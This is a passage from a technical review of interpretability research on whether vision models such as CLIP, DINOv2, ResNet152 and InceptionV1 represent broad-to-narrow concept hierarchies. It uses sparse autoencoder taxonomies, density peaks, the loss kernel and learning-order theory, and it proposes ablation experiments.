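Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs with about 6,144 features each on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They set aside 500,000 images for building the graphs and another 500,000 for scoring them. They raised the threshold for a link to 0.9 and kept only the 64 strongest features on each image, so an average feature fires on about 1% of images. Two unrelated features would therefore almost never reach the threshold by chance.

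They also cleaned up the graphs by dropping features that fired on fewer than 20 images, top-level features with fewer than five descendants, and features with more than about 300 children. They then removed any direct link that duplicated a longer path. These rules remove a lot of noise, but they would also delete a valid top-level whale feature if its only descendants were two species of whale.

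The results for CLIP are averages over three training runs. Top-level features have depth 1, so depth 3 is two links further down.

| Type of SAE | Linked features | Parent–child groups | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE (different sparsity penalties for groups of features) | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sets of features | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
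| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE (built-in tree) | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

The plain TopK SAE does surprisingly well, even though nothing in its training rewards a hierarchy. About a third of its features are in the graph, parents are usually more abstract than their children, and siblings are similar. But its parents often fire without any of their children, and the strengths of parents and children don't match well. The EWG-SAE does no better.

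The Matryoshka SAE with nested sets did worse than its design would suggest. Its abstractness score was close to chance, and the images for each feature were hardly more alike than randomly chosen ones. Grandien and colleagues conclude that it learned mainly abstract features, but the scores would look the same if many of the features were incoherent.

The other Matryoshka SAE, in which the number of active features varies, was the only one with much depth. This is unexpected, because an SAE that reconstructs its input from a few features tends to learn narrow ones whenever the dictionary has room. The likely explanation is that this SAE was under less pressure to be sparse. Its training loss combined eight reconstructions, with between 64 and 6,144 active features, and the reconstructions with more than 64 received 28/36 of the total weight. When many features can be active, including a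 parent feature still leaves room for finer ones. Peng and colleagues similarly found less splitting when they allowed more active features. The comparison doesn't include a plain TopK SAE trained with a larger k, so it can't separate the effect of nesting from that of weaker sparsity.

The extra depth also adds less detail than one might expect from the counts. Features at depth 2 have clearly more specific images than those at depth 1, but there is little change further down. Many of the deeper features may be near-duplicates. Two corgi features that fire on nearly the same photographs, for example, add links to the graph without dividing corgis any further. Grandien and colleagues measured the overlap between siblings as the number of images on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. About 1,700 features, roughly half of those in the graph, had an overlap above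 0.5 with their closest sibling. The average overlap with the closest sibling was 0.07 at depth 1 but almost 0.5 at depths 2 to 4.

Refinement follows a similar pattern. This SAE's top-level features rarely fire together with their children, while deeper features often do. The hierarchy is therefore weakest at the top level, where the broadest categories should be.

### An empty graph and an imposed tree

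The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed CLIP's vectors best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for TopK, but its graph was empty. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm, which seldom picks similar features together. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the method's designers expected parent and child features to be perpendicular, and subtracting one of two perpendicular features from a vector leaves the other's contribution unchanged. If the SAE had represented corgis with an animal feature, a dog feature and a corgi feature, all three would have fired together and the graph would have linked them. The SAE probably learned few such features from CLIP.

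Grandien and colleagues also tried linking features by the similarity of their activations instead. This gave the matching-pursuit SAE a graph of about 500 features, but parents fired only 12% of the times their children did and were more abstract than their children in only 3% of pairs.

The H-SAE has the opposite problem. Its fixed tree has 361 parents with 16 children each, and its scores for implication and refinement are high by design. Its abstractness score is close to zero, while chance would give 0.5. The score is low because the children's images have so little in common that they count as more abstract than the fairly coherent parents, not because the tree puts broad categories below narrow ones. In one example, the parent responds to kitchens and living rooms, but the children have no clear connection to either.

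The settings may have contributed to this result. Grandien and colleagues gave each parent a subspace of 16 dimensions, where Muchane and colleagues used four or eight, and trained on far fewer vectors than the billion in the original language-model study. Even so, the result shows that a dictionary's features can activate together with perfect regularity without forming meaningful categories.

All these graphs describe the same encoder and the same photographs, yet the number of groups ranges from none to 1,372. The size of a graph therefore reflects the dictionary method more than it reflects CLIP. Grandien and colleagues repeated the comparison on DINOv2 and on Gemma-4 E2B, a multimodal language model, and found similar differences between the SAE types. They concluded that the difficulty lies mainly in how SAEs are trained. The DINOv2 graphs were generally smaller, with 833 linked features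 for TopK and 1,976 for the deeper Matryoshka SAE.

The Gemma-4 results come from patches, but the CLIP and DINOv2 graphs come from whole-image vectors, which Wittenmayer and colleagues had warned could produce false links. A threshold of 0.9 excludes chance associations, but a link between cows and fields would still pass if nearly every cow in the collection stood in a field.

### Soft absorption

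A graph with a threshold of 0.9 leaves out most cases of ordinary absorption, in which the parent feature stops firing, because the parent's link to the child disappears. Grandien and colleagues found, among the remaining links, a gradual form they call soft absorption, where the parent still fires but weakens as the child gets stronger.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let a be the direction for "animal" and d the direction for what distinguishes dogs, and suppose the network represents a dog photograph as s · a + t · d. If the dictionary's dog feature has absorbed a share δ of the animal direction, it points along d + δa (ignoring its length). The photograph then equals

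(s − δt) · a + t · (d + δa)

so the animal feature has an activation of s − δt. With s = 3 and δ = 0.5, it falls from 2 to 1 as t rises from 2 to 4, although the network's animal component hasn't changed. At t = 6 it reaches zero, and soft absorption has become the ordinary kind.

The average correlation between parents and children was positive for every type of SAE that had a graph, but each type also had a substantial number of groups with a negative correlation. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but didn't remove the soft form, and the H-SAE's fixed tree didn't prevent it either. Chanin and colleagues had already seen parents weaken in this way on artificial data and called it partial absorption. The new results show that something similar is common in dictionaries trained on images.

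The two measures of strength aren't conclusive, however. Comparing the strengths of parent and child assumes that both use the same scale. If CLIP represents "animal" more faintly than "corgi", a perfect dictionary would fail that test. The correlation avoids this problem, but it could also be negative because the network's own animal component is weaker in photographs where the breed is obvious. To check, researchers could train a linear probe for "animal" on the activation vectors, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters, and see whether its output falls when the parent feature does.

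Soft absorption makes a dictionary misleading. On the clearest photographs of a corgi, the corgi feature may contain much of the evidence for "dog", so the dog feature would look less important than the network's dog component is.

### Angels among the birds

The most detailed example from Grandien and colleagues comes from the deeper Matryoshka SAE on CLIP. A general bird feature has children for various types of bird, and the chicken feature divides further into roosters, hens and eggs. This is how a category hierarchy should look, except that eggs aren't a kind of chicken. Angels are also grouped under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers, so the grouping seems to be based at least partly on appearance rather than meaning.

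The eggs also show why a parent feature can reasonably be weaker than its child. A photograph can clearly show an egg without giving strong evidence that it came from a chicken.

In another example, a feature for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, with two narrower features under billiards. A billiards table looks nothing like a swimming pool, but the word "pool" appears in captions of both. Grandien and colleagues conclude that CLIP's training on captions shaped the group, so this part of the hierarchy appears to come from the words in the training data rather than the pictures. Finding no such group in DINOv2, which learned without captions, would support this. The sibling measure wouldn't reveal the group as odd, because it uses CLIP's own vectors, which are close together for the two kinds of pool.

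Other groups make less sense. An automatic naming method labelled one parent "asheville", though it responds mainly to birds flying against an open sky. Its children include features for the moon and plants. Another parent, labelled "moroccan", has several children that respond to placeholder graphics. Grandien and colleagues say most groups from this SAE are interpretable, but they give no count, and the examples are hand-picked.

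### A check against ImageNet's tree

To test the measures, Grandien and colleagues applied some of them to ImageNet's WordNet hierarchy, treating each category as a feature that fires on its own images. In 94% of the parent–child pairs, the parent's images were more varied than the child's. Sibling categories had an average similarity of 0.86.

The first result is weaker support than it seems, because a meaningless tree could also get a perfect abstractness score. For example, a category containing corgis, teapots and daisies would have more varied images than any of the three classes alone. The sibling measure should detect such a category, but the check doesn't include a scrambled tree for comparison. It also doesn't test any of the measures that depend on activation strength, since a class label is either present or absent.

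Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between image vectors is only a stand-in for human judgement, and recommend inspecting the groups as well. They also note that the graph-building method uses just one of their requirements, co-activation, and may not find the best graph for every SAE. When they varied the threshold, the graphs changed in size but the differences between SAE types stayed much the same.

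### Stable counts and stable trees

Grandien and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting weights and found that the counts hardly changed. The number of linked features had a standard deviation of 42 for the TopK SAE and 19 for the deeper Matryoshka SAE. The researchers take this as a sign that the learned structures aren't sensitive to the training process. But similar counts don't show that the runs produced the same groups. Two runs could each produce 225 groups, yet one might have a dog feature with eight breeds below it, and the other a feature for brown animals on grass with eight different features below it.

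Other research suggests that the features themselves often change from one training run to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with different random seeds on language models and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, while SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so even a feature with a clear set of corgi images may not appear in another run.

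Vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how well two dictionaries agree by pairing their features in the best possible way and averaging the cosine similarities:

stability = (1/n) · Σ d_i · d′_i, summed over the n matched pairs

TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with four different seeds scored about 0.5, where identical dictionaries would score 1. Fel and colleagues interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the features recur when the seed changes and half are new, though a moderate match for every feature would give the same average. They made dictionaries more stable by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors.

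A tree is harder to reproduce than a single feature, because a link recurs only if the features at both ends do. If half of the features recurred, independently of one another, a quarter of the links would have both ends, and an eighth of three-feature chains, such as animal to dog to corgi, would be complete. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and found that the features that nearly always recurred fired more than twice as often as those that almost never recurred. If the same holds for images, the broad features at the top of a tree, which fire more often, should be more reproducible than the narrower ones below them.

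Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same subspace, although their individual directions differed. Each run seemed to divide the same region differently. In a vision model, this could mean that every run has a region for dogs but splits it into different finer features. The region would then be a property of the network and the data, while the finer features would depend on the training run.

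The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, again on language models. Some features added information the smaller SAE had missed, some were narrower versions of features it already had, and some combined several of its features. They illustrate the combined features with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. The larger dictionary then lacks "blue" and "square", the natural parents of "blue square".

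Grandien and colleagues used only one dictionary size, so their results don't show whether the bird or pool groups would survive in a larger SAE. Researchers could test the trees directly by matching the features of two runs and counting how many parent–child links appear in both, then repeating the comparison across dictionary sizes. The published counts and average scores aren't enough for this test because they don't identify which features are linked.

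## Evidence from methods other than feature taxonomies

The hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues found depended heavily on the type of SAE. Researchers have avoided this problem by looking for broad and narrow groups without fitting a dictionary. They have studied a classifier's mistakes, how images cluster inside it, and the effect of small changes to its weights. All three approaches yield groups that resemble those in WordNet. Most of the results come from classifiers rather than encoders.

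Much of this work also concerns whether broad distinctions come before fine ones, either across a network's layers or during training. In a trained network, earlier layers might separate animals from objects before later layers separate corgis from beagles. During training, a network might learn to tell animals from objects long before it can tell breeds apart. Neither order implies the other. For example, a network could learn the broad distinction early in training and still make it in the same late layer that distinguishes the breeds.

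### Groups in a classifier's mistakes

The earliest of these studies, by Alsallakh and colleagues in 2017, used confusion matrices, which count how often a classifier gives images of one class the label of another. The errors fell into groups like those in WordNet. The study also found that early layers could separate broad groups of classes after a few epochs (passes through the training images), while later layers needed many more epochs to separate individual classes.

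Confusions may reflect only visual similarity. They also become rarer as classifiers improve, and a perfect classifier would have none to study.

### How density peaks are computed

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for groups in the activation vectors themselves. They chose 300 ImageNet classes at random, took 300 training images from each, and passed all 90,000 through ResNet152, a convolutional classifier with 152 layers. At each layer they looked for places where the vectors were crowded together. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis, gives the method in more detail:

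1. Estimate the density ρ around each image from the distance r to its 30th nearest neighbour, using ρ = 30/(N · ω · r^d). N is the number of images, d is the number of dimensions the vectors effectively occupy, and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.
2. Call an image a peak if it has a higher density than its 30 nearest neighbours and isn't among the 30 nearest neighbours of any denser image. Assign every other image to the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
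3. Find the saddle between each pair of adjacent peaks, which is the densest point on their border. If a peak is hardly denser than the saddle, so that chance could explain the difference, merge the two peaks.
4. Build a tree by joining the two peaks with the densest saddle between them, then repeating the step with the groups that result.

For example, suppose the logarithm of the saddle density is 5 between corgis and beagles, 2 between corgis and teapots, and 1 between beagles and teapots. The two dog breeds join first. The method then averages 2 and 1, so the teapots join the dog branch at 1.5. None of these steps uses class labels, so researchers can use the labels afterwards to check the result.

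### Broad groups before fine ones across layers

In ResNet152, the peaks changed from layer to layer as follows:

| Layer | Contents of the density peaks |
|---|---|
| 0 (the pixels) | Two large peaks, roughly light images and dark images |
| 34 | A single peak |
| 97 | Two large peaks, one mostly animals and one mostly artefacts |
| 142 | The same two peaks, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | Some smaller peaks, such as one for convertibles and minivans and one for Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows |
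| 148 | Many more peaks, including insects, birds, ships and buildings, and some single classes such as piggy banks |
| 152 | About one peak per class |

Most of the fine sorting happens near the end of the network. On average, about 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours had the same label as the image at layer 142, compared with 72% by the end.

The division at layer 97 is only partial. Doimo and colleagues measured it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 on average for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. Between layers 97 and 142, the score for animals and artefacts rose to only 0.22. For two groups of equal size, the index is (2q − 1)², where q is the share of images in the correct group, so a score of 0.22 means that about 73% of the images were grouped correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

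At the output, the tree of animal peaks first separates mammals from other animals, and then separates groups such as dogs, birds and reptiles. The densest saddles are between similar breeds of dog. Doimo and colleagues found the resemblance to an evolutionary tree astonishing, though they judged it by eye and attributed it to related animals looking alike. The dogs in the early peak at layer 145 also look alike, since Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows all have thick, fluffy coats.

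Doimo repeated the analysis on other networks. VGG19, an older convolutional classifier, also formed two large groups before smaller ones. One was 70% animals and the other 57% objects, so the division was again rough. A vision transformer sorted the images more gradually, and some peaks for single classes appeared in its middle layers at about the same point as the first large groups of animals. The progression from broad groups to finer ones across layers is therefore clearest in convolutional networks.

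Doimo also trained linear probes on each layer. In ResNet152, accuracy for animals versus objects stopped rising around layer 124, while accuracy for the 300 classes kept rising until layer 151. This agrees with the density peaks, but choosing between two options is easier than choosing among 300, so accuracy might level off sooner for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would train probes to distinguish two random halves of the 300 classes. If those probes levelled off later than the ones for animals and objects, the number of options alone would not explain why the broad category is available earlier than the 300 classes.

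### A network that runs from specific to abstract

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, report what seems to be the opposite order. They trained a three-layer network on CLIP's activation vectors for ImageNet photographs, giving each layer its own objective instead of training all layers together on one final error. Each layer had to respond strongly to the sum of two images from the same category and weakly to the sum of two images from different categories.

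In examples from Tang and colleagues, a first-layer neuron responded to eggnog. A second-layer neuron responded to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, which all fasten or link things, and a third-layer neuron responded to water in the background. They conclude that the features become more abstract with depth.

This doesn't contradict the results for ResNet152. The network here starts from the output of CLIP, which has already processed the image, so its first layer is not comparable to a classifier's first layer. The examples also don't form a category hierarchy, because a padlock is not a kind of watery background. Tang and colleagues used language models to test whether the strongest images for each of 430 neurons had a common theme, but the evidence for the order itself is a set of example images.

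The researchers also gave the network about 300 coarse category labels, and each category had its own set of neurons that shared no weights with the other sets. They trained other networks from scratch with the same method, but reported only those networks' classification accuracy.

### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, studied a classifier through its weights. If a network uses the same weights to recognise two photographs, a change to those weights should affect both. They made thousands of slightly altered copies of a trained InceptionV1 and recorded how well each copy did on each photograph. The loss kernel is the covariance of two photographs' losses over these copies:

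K(i, j) = Cov(ℓ_i(w), ℓ_j(w))

Here ℓ_i(w) is the loss on photograph i with weights w. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation, R, between −1 and 1. The invented example below uses four copies:

| Copy | Loss on a corgi | Loss on a beagle | Loss on a teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The corgi and beagle losses rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. The teapot's losses have a correlation of 0 with both.

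Arbitrary changes to the weights would ruin the classifier, so Adam and colleagues sampled altered weights with a probability proportional to

exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where L is the training loss and w* stands for the original weights. The first factor favours weights that still classify well, and the second favours weights close to the original. To draw a sample, they started at w* and took many small steps that followed the gradient, added random noise and pulled the weights back towards w*. For InceptionV1 this produced 7,500 altered copies.

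The first test of the method used a small network trained on two separate tasks, addition and division modulo 97. The kernel separated the inputs by task, and the covariances between the two tasks were close to zero.

### A map of 10,000 photographs

For InceptionV1, Adam and colleagues computed correlations between 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs, used 1 − R as the distance, and drew a map with UMAP. Animals and things formed the two main regions, with fruit and vegetables between them. Within the animal region, dogs were next to other mammals such as primates, which were next to birds, while reptiles, crustaceans and insects had their own areas nearby. Within the region of things, musical instruments and vehicles formed groups.

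Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to a top level of plants, animals and objects in a classifier. Fruit and vegetables lie between the two regions, and WordNet also puts them outside both organisms and artefacts. Their position may mean little, though, because the overall layout of a UMAP map is unreliable. ImageNet also has too few other plants to show whether they would be grouped with the fruit and vegetables.

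To compare the kernel with WordNet, Adam and colleagues took each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours, leaving out those with the same label. They counted how often a photograph and its neighbour shared a WordNet category at a given depth in the tree, and divided this by the rate for the whole dataset. They call this ratio the lift, and a value above 1 is meant to indicate a better match than chance. They report that the lift was above 1, but plotted it as curves instead of listing the values. It was highest for categories at middle depths, and rose with the depth of the photograph's own class.

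The baseline may be too low. As printed, the formula divides a rate for photographs at one depth by a rate for all pairs in the collection. Dogs make up 11.8% of ImageNet's classes, so two random photographs both show dogs about 1.4% of the time, but a random neighbour of a dog photograph also shows a dog 11.8% of the time. Many of the deepest classes are dog breeds, so photographs at those depths could have a lift of up to about 8.5 for the category "dog" even with random neighbours. This problem disappears if the researchers calculated the baseline separately for each depth, although the formula doesn't include that step.

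The match also depends on γ, which controls how close the altered weights stay to the original ones. A photograph's neighbours tended to have similar colours when γ was low and to belong to nearby WordNet categories when it was high. The main map used a high value, and the kernel changed little between high values, but a low value would have produced a much weaker hierarchy.

### Why gradient descent may learn broad distinctions first

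Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out why a network might learn broad distinctions before fine ones. They studied a simplified linear network with two layers of weights, trained to output an item's properties when given its name.

Four items illustrate their argument: a corgi, a beagle, a daisy and a rose. All four are alive, the two dogs can move, the two flowers have petals, and each item has one property that the others lack. A table of ones and zeros can record these facts, with a column for each item and a row for each of the seven properties. Up to a constant factor, its entries are the correlations between the inputs (the items) and the outputs (the properties). A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into separate patterns, each with a strength s called its singular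 value.

| Pattern | Corgi | Beagle | Daisy | Rose | Strength s | Time until half learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Dogs versus flowers | + | + | − | − | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Corgi versus beagle | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.45 |
| Daisy versus rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 3.45 |

If a is the amount of a pattern that the network has learned, gradient descent changes it at the rate

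da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The network has fully learned the pattern when a reaches s. The times in the table assume that a starts at 0.001, and the unit of time depends on the learning rate. The factor a appears because each layer learns in proportion to the other layer's weights, which start close to zero. While a is small, it grows roughly as e^(2st), so the network learns stronger patterns sooner. Broad distinctions are stronger in this example because they involve more items.

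The order of learning depends on the network's depth as well as the tree in the data. In a network with a single layer of weights, the equation is da/dt = s − a, and every pattern is half learned at the same time, about t = 0.69.

An image classifier does the opposite task, taking the properties as input and naming the item. If the columns of the table are the inputs and the four names are the outputs, the equation becomes da/dt = 2sa(1 − sa), and the order stays the same. The names don't group the items, so the tree must come from similarities between the inputs. If all the classes looked equally different from one another, the strengths would all be the same and the theory would predict no order.

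In this theory, a pattern is also stronger when more examples share it. ImageNet has so many dogs that a network might learn early what they have in common, even though "dog" is narrower than many other categories. Real classifiers have many layers and nonlinear steps, so the theory suggests what to expect from them but doesn't prove it.

### The order during training

The loss kernel shows this order in InceptionV1. Adam and colleagues computed it at several points in training and drew a map each time:

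| Training step | Structure of the map |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none |
| 710 | A rough separation of animals and things |
| 1,388 | A distinct cluster of dogs |
| 3,290 | Many separate subgroups |
| 5,298 | Well-defined regions that resemble WordNet |

The early dog cluster fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether a category's breadth or its frequency matters more. Researchers could test this by training the network on a version of ImageNet with only a few dog breeds and checking whether the cluster still appears as early. Adam and colleagues also compare the maps by eye and report no score for how well each one separates the groups.

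Doimo followed the output layer of ResNet152 through 90 epochs of training. After the first epoch, about 90% of an image's nearest neighbours were on the same side of the division between animals and objects, compared with about half expected by chance. The match between peaks and single classes, measured by the adjusted Rand index, rose steadily throughout training to about 0.45, while the number of peaks grew from 57 to 394. So the output layer placed animals near other animals long before it had separate peaks for most classes.

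The results from sparse dictionaries are less clear. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small vision transformer for 300 epochs and fitted SAEs to the class token at different layers and epochs. They then sorted features by the classes that activated them:

| Epoch | Active features | One class | Small WordNet group | Other |
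|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 0 | 755 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 22 | 678 |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 35 | 872 |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 42 | 903 |

Features for single classes appeared before features for groups, which looks like the reverse of the expected order, but the table doesn't show whether the network learned broad categories early. Järve and colleagues counted a group only if it had between two and ten classes with the same immediate parent in WordNet, so a feature for all dogs or all animals would have been in the last column, with features that had no clear meaning. The table does show that features for small groups such as whales appeared late in this network, if at all. Feature splitting could also hide broad categories that the network represents.

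A distinction that appears early in training need not appear in an early layer. In the same study, Järve and colleagues looked for the layer in which each feature was easiest to detect. When this layer changed during training, it usually moved closer to the input, and most of this movement happened early in training. The deeper layers also settled sooner than the earlier ones, so a network doesn't simply finish its early layers and then build on them.

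### Images, labels or network?

Because confusions, density peaks and the loss kernel agree, the hierarchy is unlikely to be only a product of sparse dictionaries. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the network contributes to the hierarchy, because all the methods use ImageNet photographs, in which dogs already look like other dogs. Several comparisons help separate the network's contribution from that of the images and labels.

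The simplest check is to apply the same method to the raw pixels (layer 0). The density peaks there separated light images from dark ones, and only later layers separated animals from artefacts. The distances between raw images therefore did not reveal the broad groups, which emerged only after some processing by the network.

That processing might not require training, because even a network with random weights applies filters to an image, and some of them could happen to respond differently to fur and metal. Doimo analysed an untrained ResNet152 as a baseline and found 50 to 100 peaks in most layers, with more than 85% of the images in large clusters. The last layers had far fewer peaks than those of the trained network, so training must have produced most of the fine groups. Doimo doesn't give a score for how well the untrained network separated animals from artefacts, so we can't tell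 from this baseline whether the broad groups also depend on training.

The loss kernel of an untrained InceptionV1 had almost no structure. This control shows that training links the losses of different dog breeds, but not whether photographs of dogs already had similar activations inside the untrained network. An untrained classifier's final weights for "corgi" are random and unrelated to those for "beagle". Even if a corgi and a beagle photograph had exactly the same activation vector just before the last layer, a change in that vector would affect the two class scores independently, and the losses would show almost no correlation.

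Adam and colleagues also found that labels alone can create correlations. With only ten sampling steps from an untrained network, they could recover every photograph's label from the kernel, because noise in the final weights for a class affects all photographs with that label. They therefore removed the links between photographs with the same label before drawing their maps, since some clusters would otherwise have reflected the labels rather than anything the network had learned.

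A network can learn to separate animals from objects without labels. Doimo examined Image GPT, which learns to generate images without them. In its middle layers, most of the medium-sized clusters consisted at least 95% of animals or at least 95% of objects. The model's density peaks didn't match ImageNet's classes, but about 35% of an image's nearest neighbours in the middle layers shared its label, almost as many as at the output of AlexNet, an early classifier. The whale features in DINOv2 also suggested that a network can separate a smaller group without labels.

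None of these studies trained a network entirely on shuffled labels. If such a network still separated animals from artefacts, the labels would not be responsible for the division. The experiment is feasible because large networks can memorise random labels perfectly, as Doimo recounts from work by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers could also combine unrelated classes, such as by giving corgis and teapots one label and beagles and kettles another. If dogs still formed a group inside the network, the group would have to come from their appearance, because the labels would no longer separate dogs from kitchenware.

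In a small experiment of this kind, done for a different purpose, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 random training images wrong labels, trained InceptionV1 on the full training set, and computed the loss kernel. The mislabelled images formed their own cluster, and their losses varied about twice as much as those of normal images. The mislabelled images had nothing in common visually, so the kernel can group images by how the network had to learn them as well as by how they look.

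## Whether a classifier uses broad features to reach its answer

Density peaks and the loss kernel both show dogs grouped together inside classifiers, but a classifier could contain such a group without using it. It might name the breed from the ears, legs and coat, with the grouping as a side effect. To find out whether a broad feature contributes to the answer, researchers have to change the feature and measure how the class scores change. They have done this for feather colours, aircraft parts and patches of sand, but apparently not for a broad category together with the narrower ones below it.

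### Three routes to "corgi"

In a coarse-to-fine account, the network first settles that the picture shows a dog, and later layers then work out the breed. A single nonlinear step is enough to make the breed depend on the broad category. Let d be the strength of a dog feature and p the strength of a feature for the details that set corgis apart from other dogs. A later unit could compute

c = ReLU(d + p − 3)

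If d and p are both 2, the unit's output is 1. If the dog feature is off (d = 0), the output is 0 unless p is above 3, so the corgi details have little effect without evidence of a dog.

In an attribute account, the network detects short legs, pointed ears, fur and a snout, and adds up the evidence each gives for each class. Corgis and beagles share many attributes, so their activation vectors are close together. A dictionary might then include a dog feature even though no step in the network uses dogs as a category.

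The network may have a dog feature and a corgi feature that work in parallel, each adding to the class scores without depending on the other.

In a coarse-to-fine network, a hierarchy would explain the order of the computation and why an early mistake about the broad category is hard to correct later. In a parallel network, it would explain how the classifier can assign a high probability to "dog" but not to any one breed. In an attribute network, it would only summarise which animals share attributes.

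The order in which a network's layers separate categories doesn't show whether it uses broad features to reach its answer. ResNet152 separates animals from artefacts well before it separates breeds. A coarse-to-fine network would do this, but a parallel network could too, by computing the broad evidence early and carrying it unchanged to the last layer.

### What a dog feature adds to the scores

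Three classes are enough to illustrate the parallel account. Suppose that, without the dog feature, a photograph scores 2 for corgi, 1 for poodle and 2 for truck. The dog feature adds 2 to both dog scores. For each score s, the softmax divides e^s by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

| Class | Score without the dog feature | Probability | Score with it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
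| Corgi | 2 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Poodle | 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Truck | 2 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.09 |

The feature raises the probability of a dog of either breed from about 0.58 to 0.91 and breaks the tie between corgi and truck. But the corgi remains about 2.7 times as likely as the poodle, because that ratio is e^(2 − 1) before and e^(4 − 3) after. A broad feature can therefore change which branch of the tree the classifier favors without affecting its choice within a branch.

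A real dog feature is unlikely to add the same amount to every breed's score. If it added 2.5 to corgi and 1.5 to poodle, its average effect on the two scores would still be 2, but the probability of corgi relative to poodle would rise by a factor of about 2.7. It would be partly a dog feature and partly a breed feature. Researchers could measure the two parts separately, as the average change in the dog scores and the spread around that average.

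A broad feature can also contribute to the scores without changing any answers. Suppose the narrow features give corgi a score of 8, poodle 7 and truck 2. The probability of a dog is then 99.8% without the broad dog feature, so it barely rises when that feature adds 2 to both breeds. Removing the feature would lower both scores but leave the prediction the same. Counting only changed predictions can therefore make a broad feature look useless.

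### What removing a feature should do

The accounts lead to different predictions about removing a broad feature and a narrow one:

| Account | Remove the dog feature | Remove the corgi feature |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse to fine | More dogs mistaken for other things, and more breeds confused | More corgis mistaken for other dogs |
| Attributes | Lower scores for all classes that share the attributes, whether dogs or not | Corgis mistaken for whatever shares their remaining attributes |
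| Parallel | More dogs mistaken for other things, but the same breed still scores highest among the dogs | More corgis mistaken for other dogs |

Removing the broad and narrow features, separately and together, can distinguish the coarse-to-fine account from the parallel one, while removing only the narrow feature can't. In a parallel network, the corgi feature affects the gap between corgi and poodle by the same amount whether or not the dog feature is present. In the coarse-to-fine example, removing p lowers the unit's output by 1 when d is 2 but doesn't change it when d is 0.

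This comparison works only in an earlier layer. At the last layer, every feature's contribution adds to the scores, so any classifier would look parallel there.

The attribute account predicts lower scores for a different set of classes than the other accounts do. If the dictionary's "dog" direction is a mixture of fur, snout and tail, removing it from a photograph of a Samoyed would also lower the score for Persian cats, which have plenty of fur. It would have less effect on the score for the Mexican hairless, an ImageNet breed with almost none. Removing a feature for dogs as a group would lower the scores for all dog breeds by similar amounts and would not change the scores for cats.

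### Most mistakes already stay within a branch

Any such experiment needs to start from the mistakes a classifier makes without intervention. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) compares two tasks on the same photographs. A ResNet-18 choosing among ten broad groups was right 96.52% of the time on average, and mistook a bird for a car in only 0.08% of cases. A network choosing among the 253 classes inside those groups was right 71.18% of the time. If the second network picked the correct group as often as the first, only about 12% of its mistakes would be in the wrong group, compared with about 90% if mistakes were random and the ten groups were equal in size.

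We would expect this pattern if a network used a broad category, but in all three accounts similar-looking classes would produce it too. The 12% figure also depends on the assumption that two differently trained networks are equally good at the broad distinction.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) divides the ImageNet classes into 11 superclasses and counts a ResNet-50's confusions between and within them. The superclasses that the network confused most were often ones that appear together in photographs, so the network may sometimes have named a second object in the picture rather than mistaken one thing for another. Within superclasses, people made more mistakes than the models did, particularly on dog breeds. An experiment on broad features could use the same 11 groups, but should leave out photographs that show several objects.

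### Taking the blue out of a blue jay

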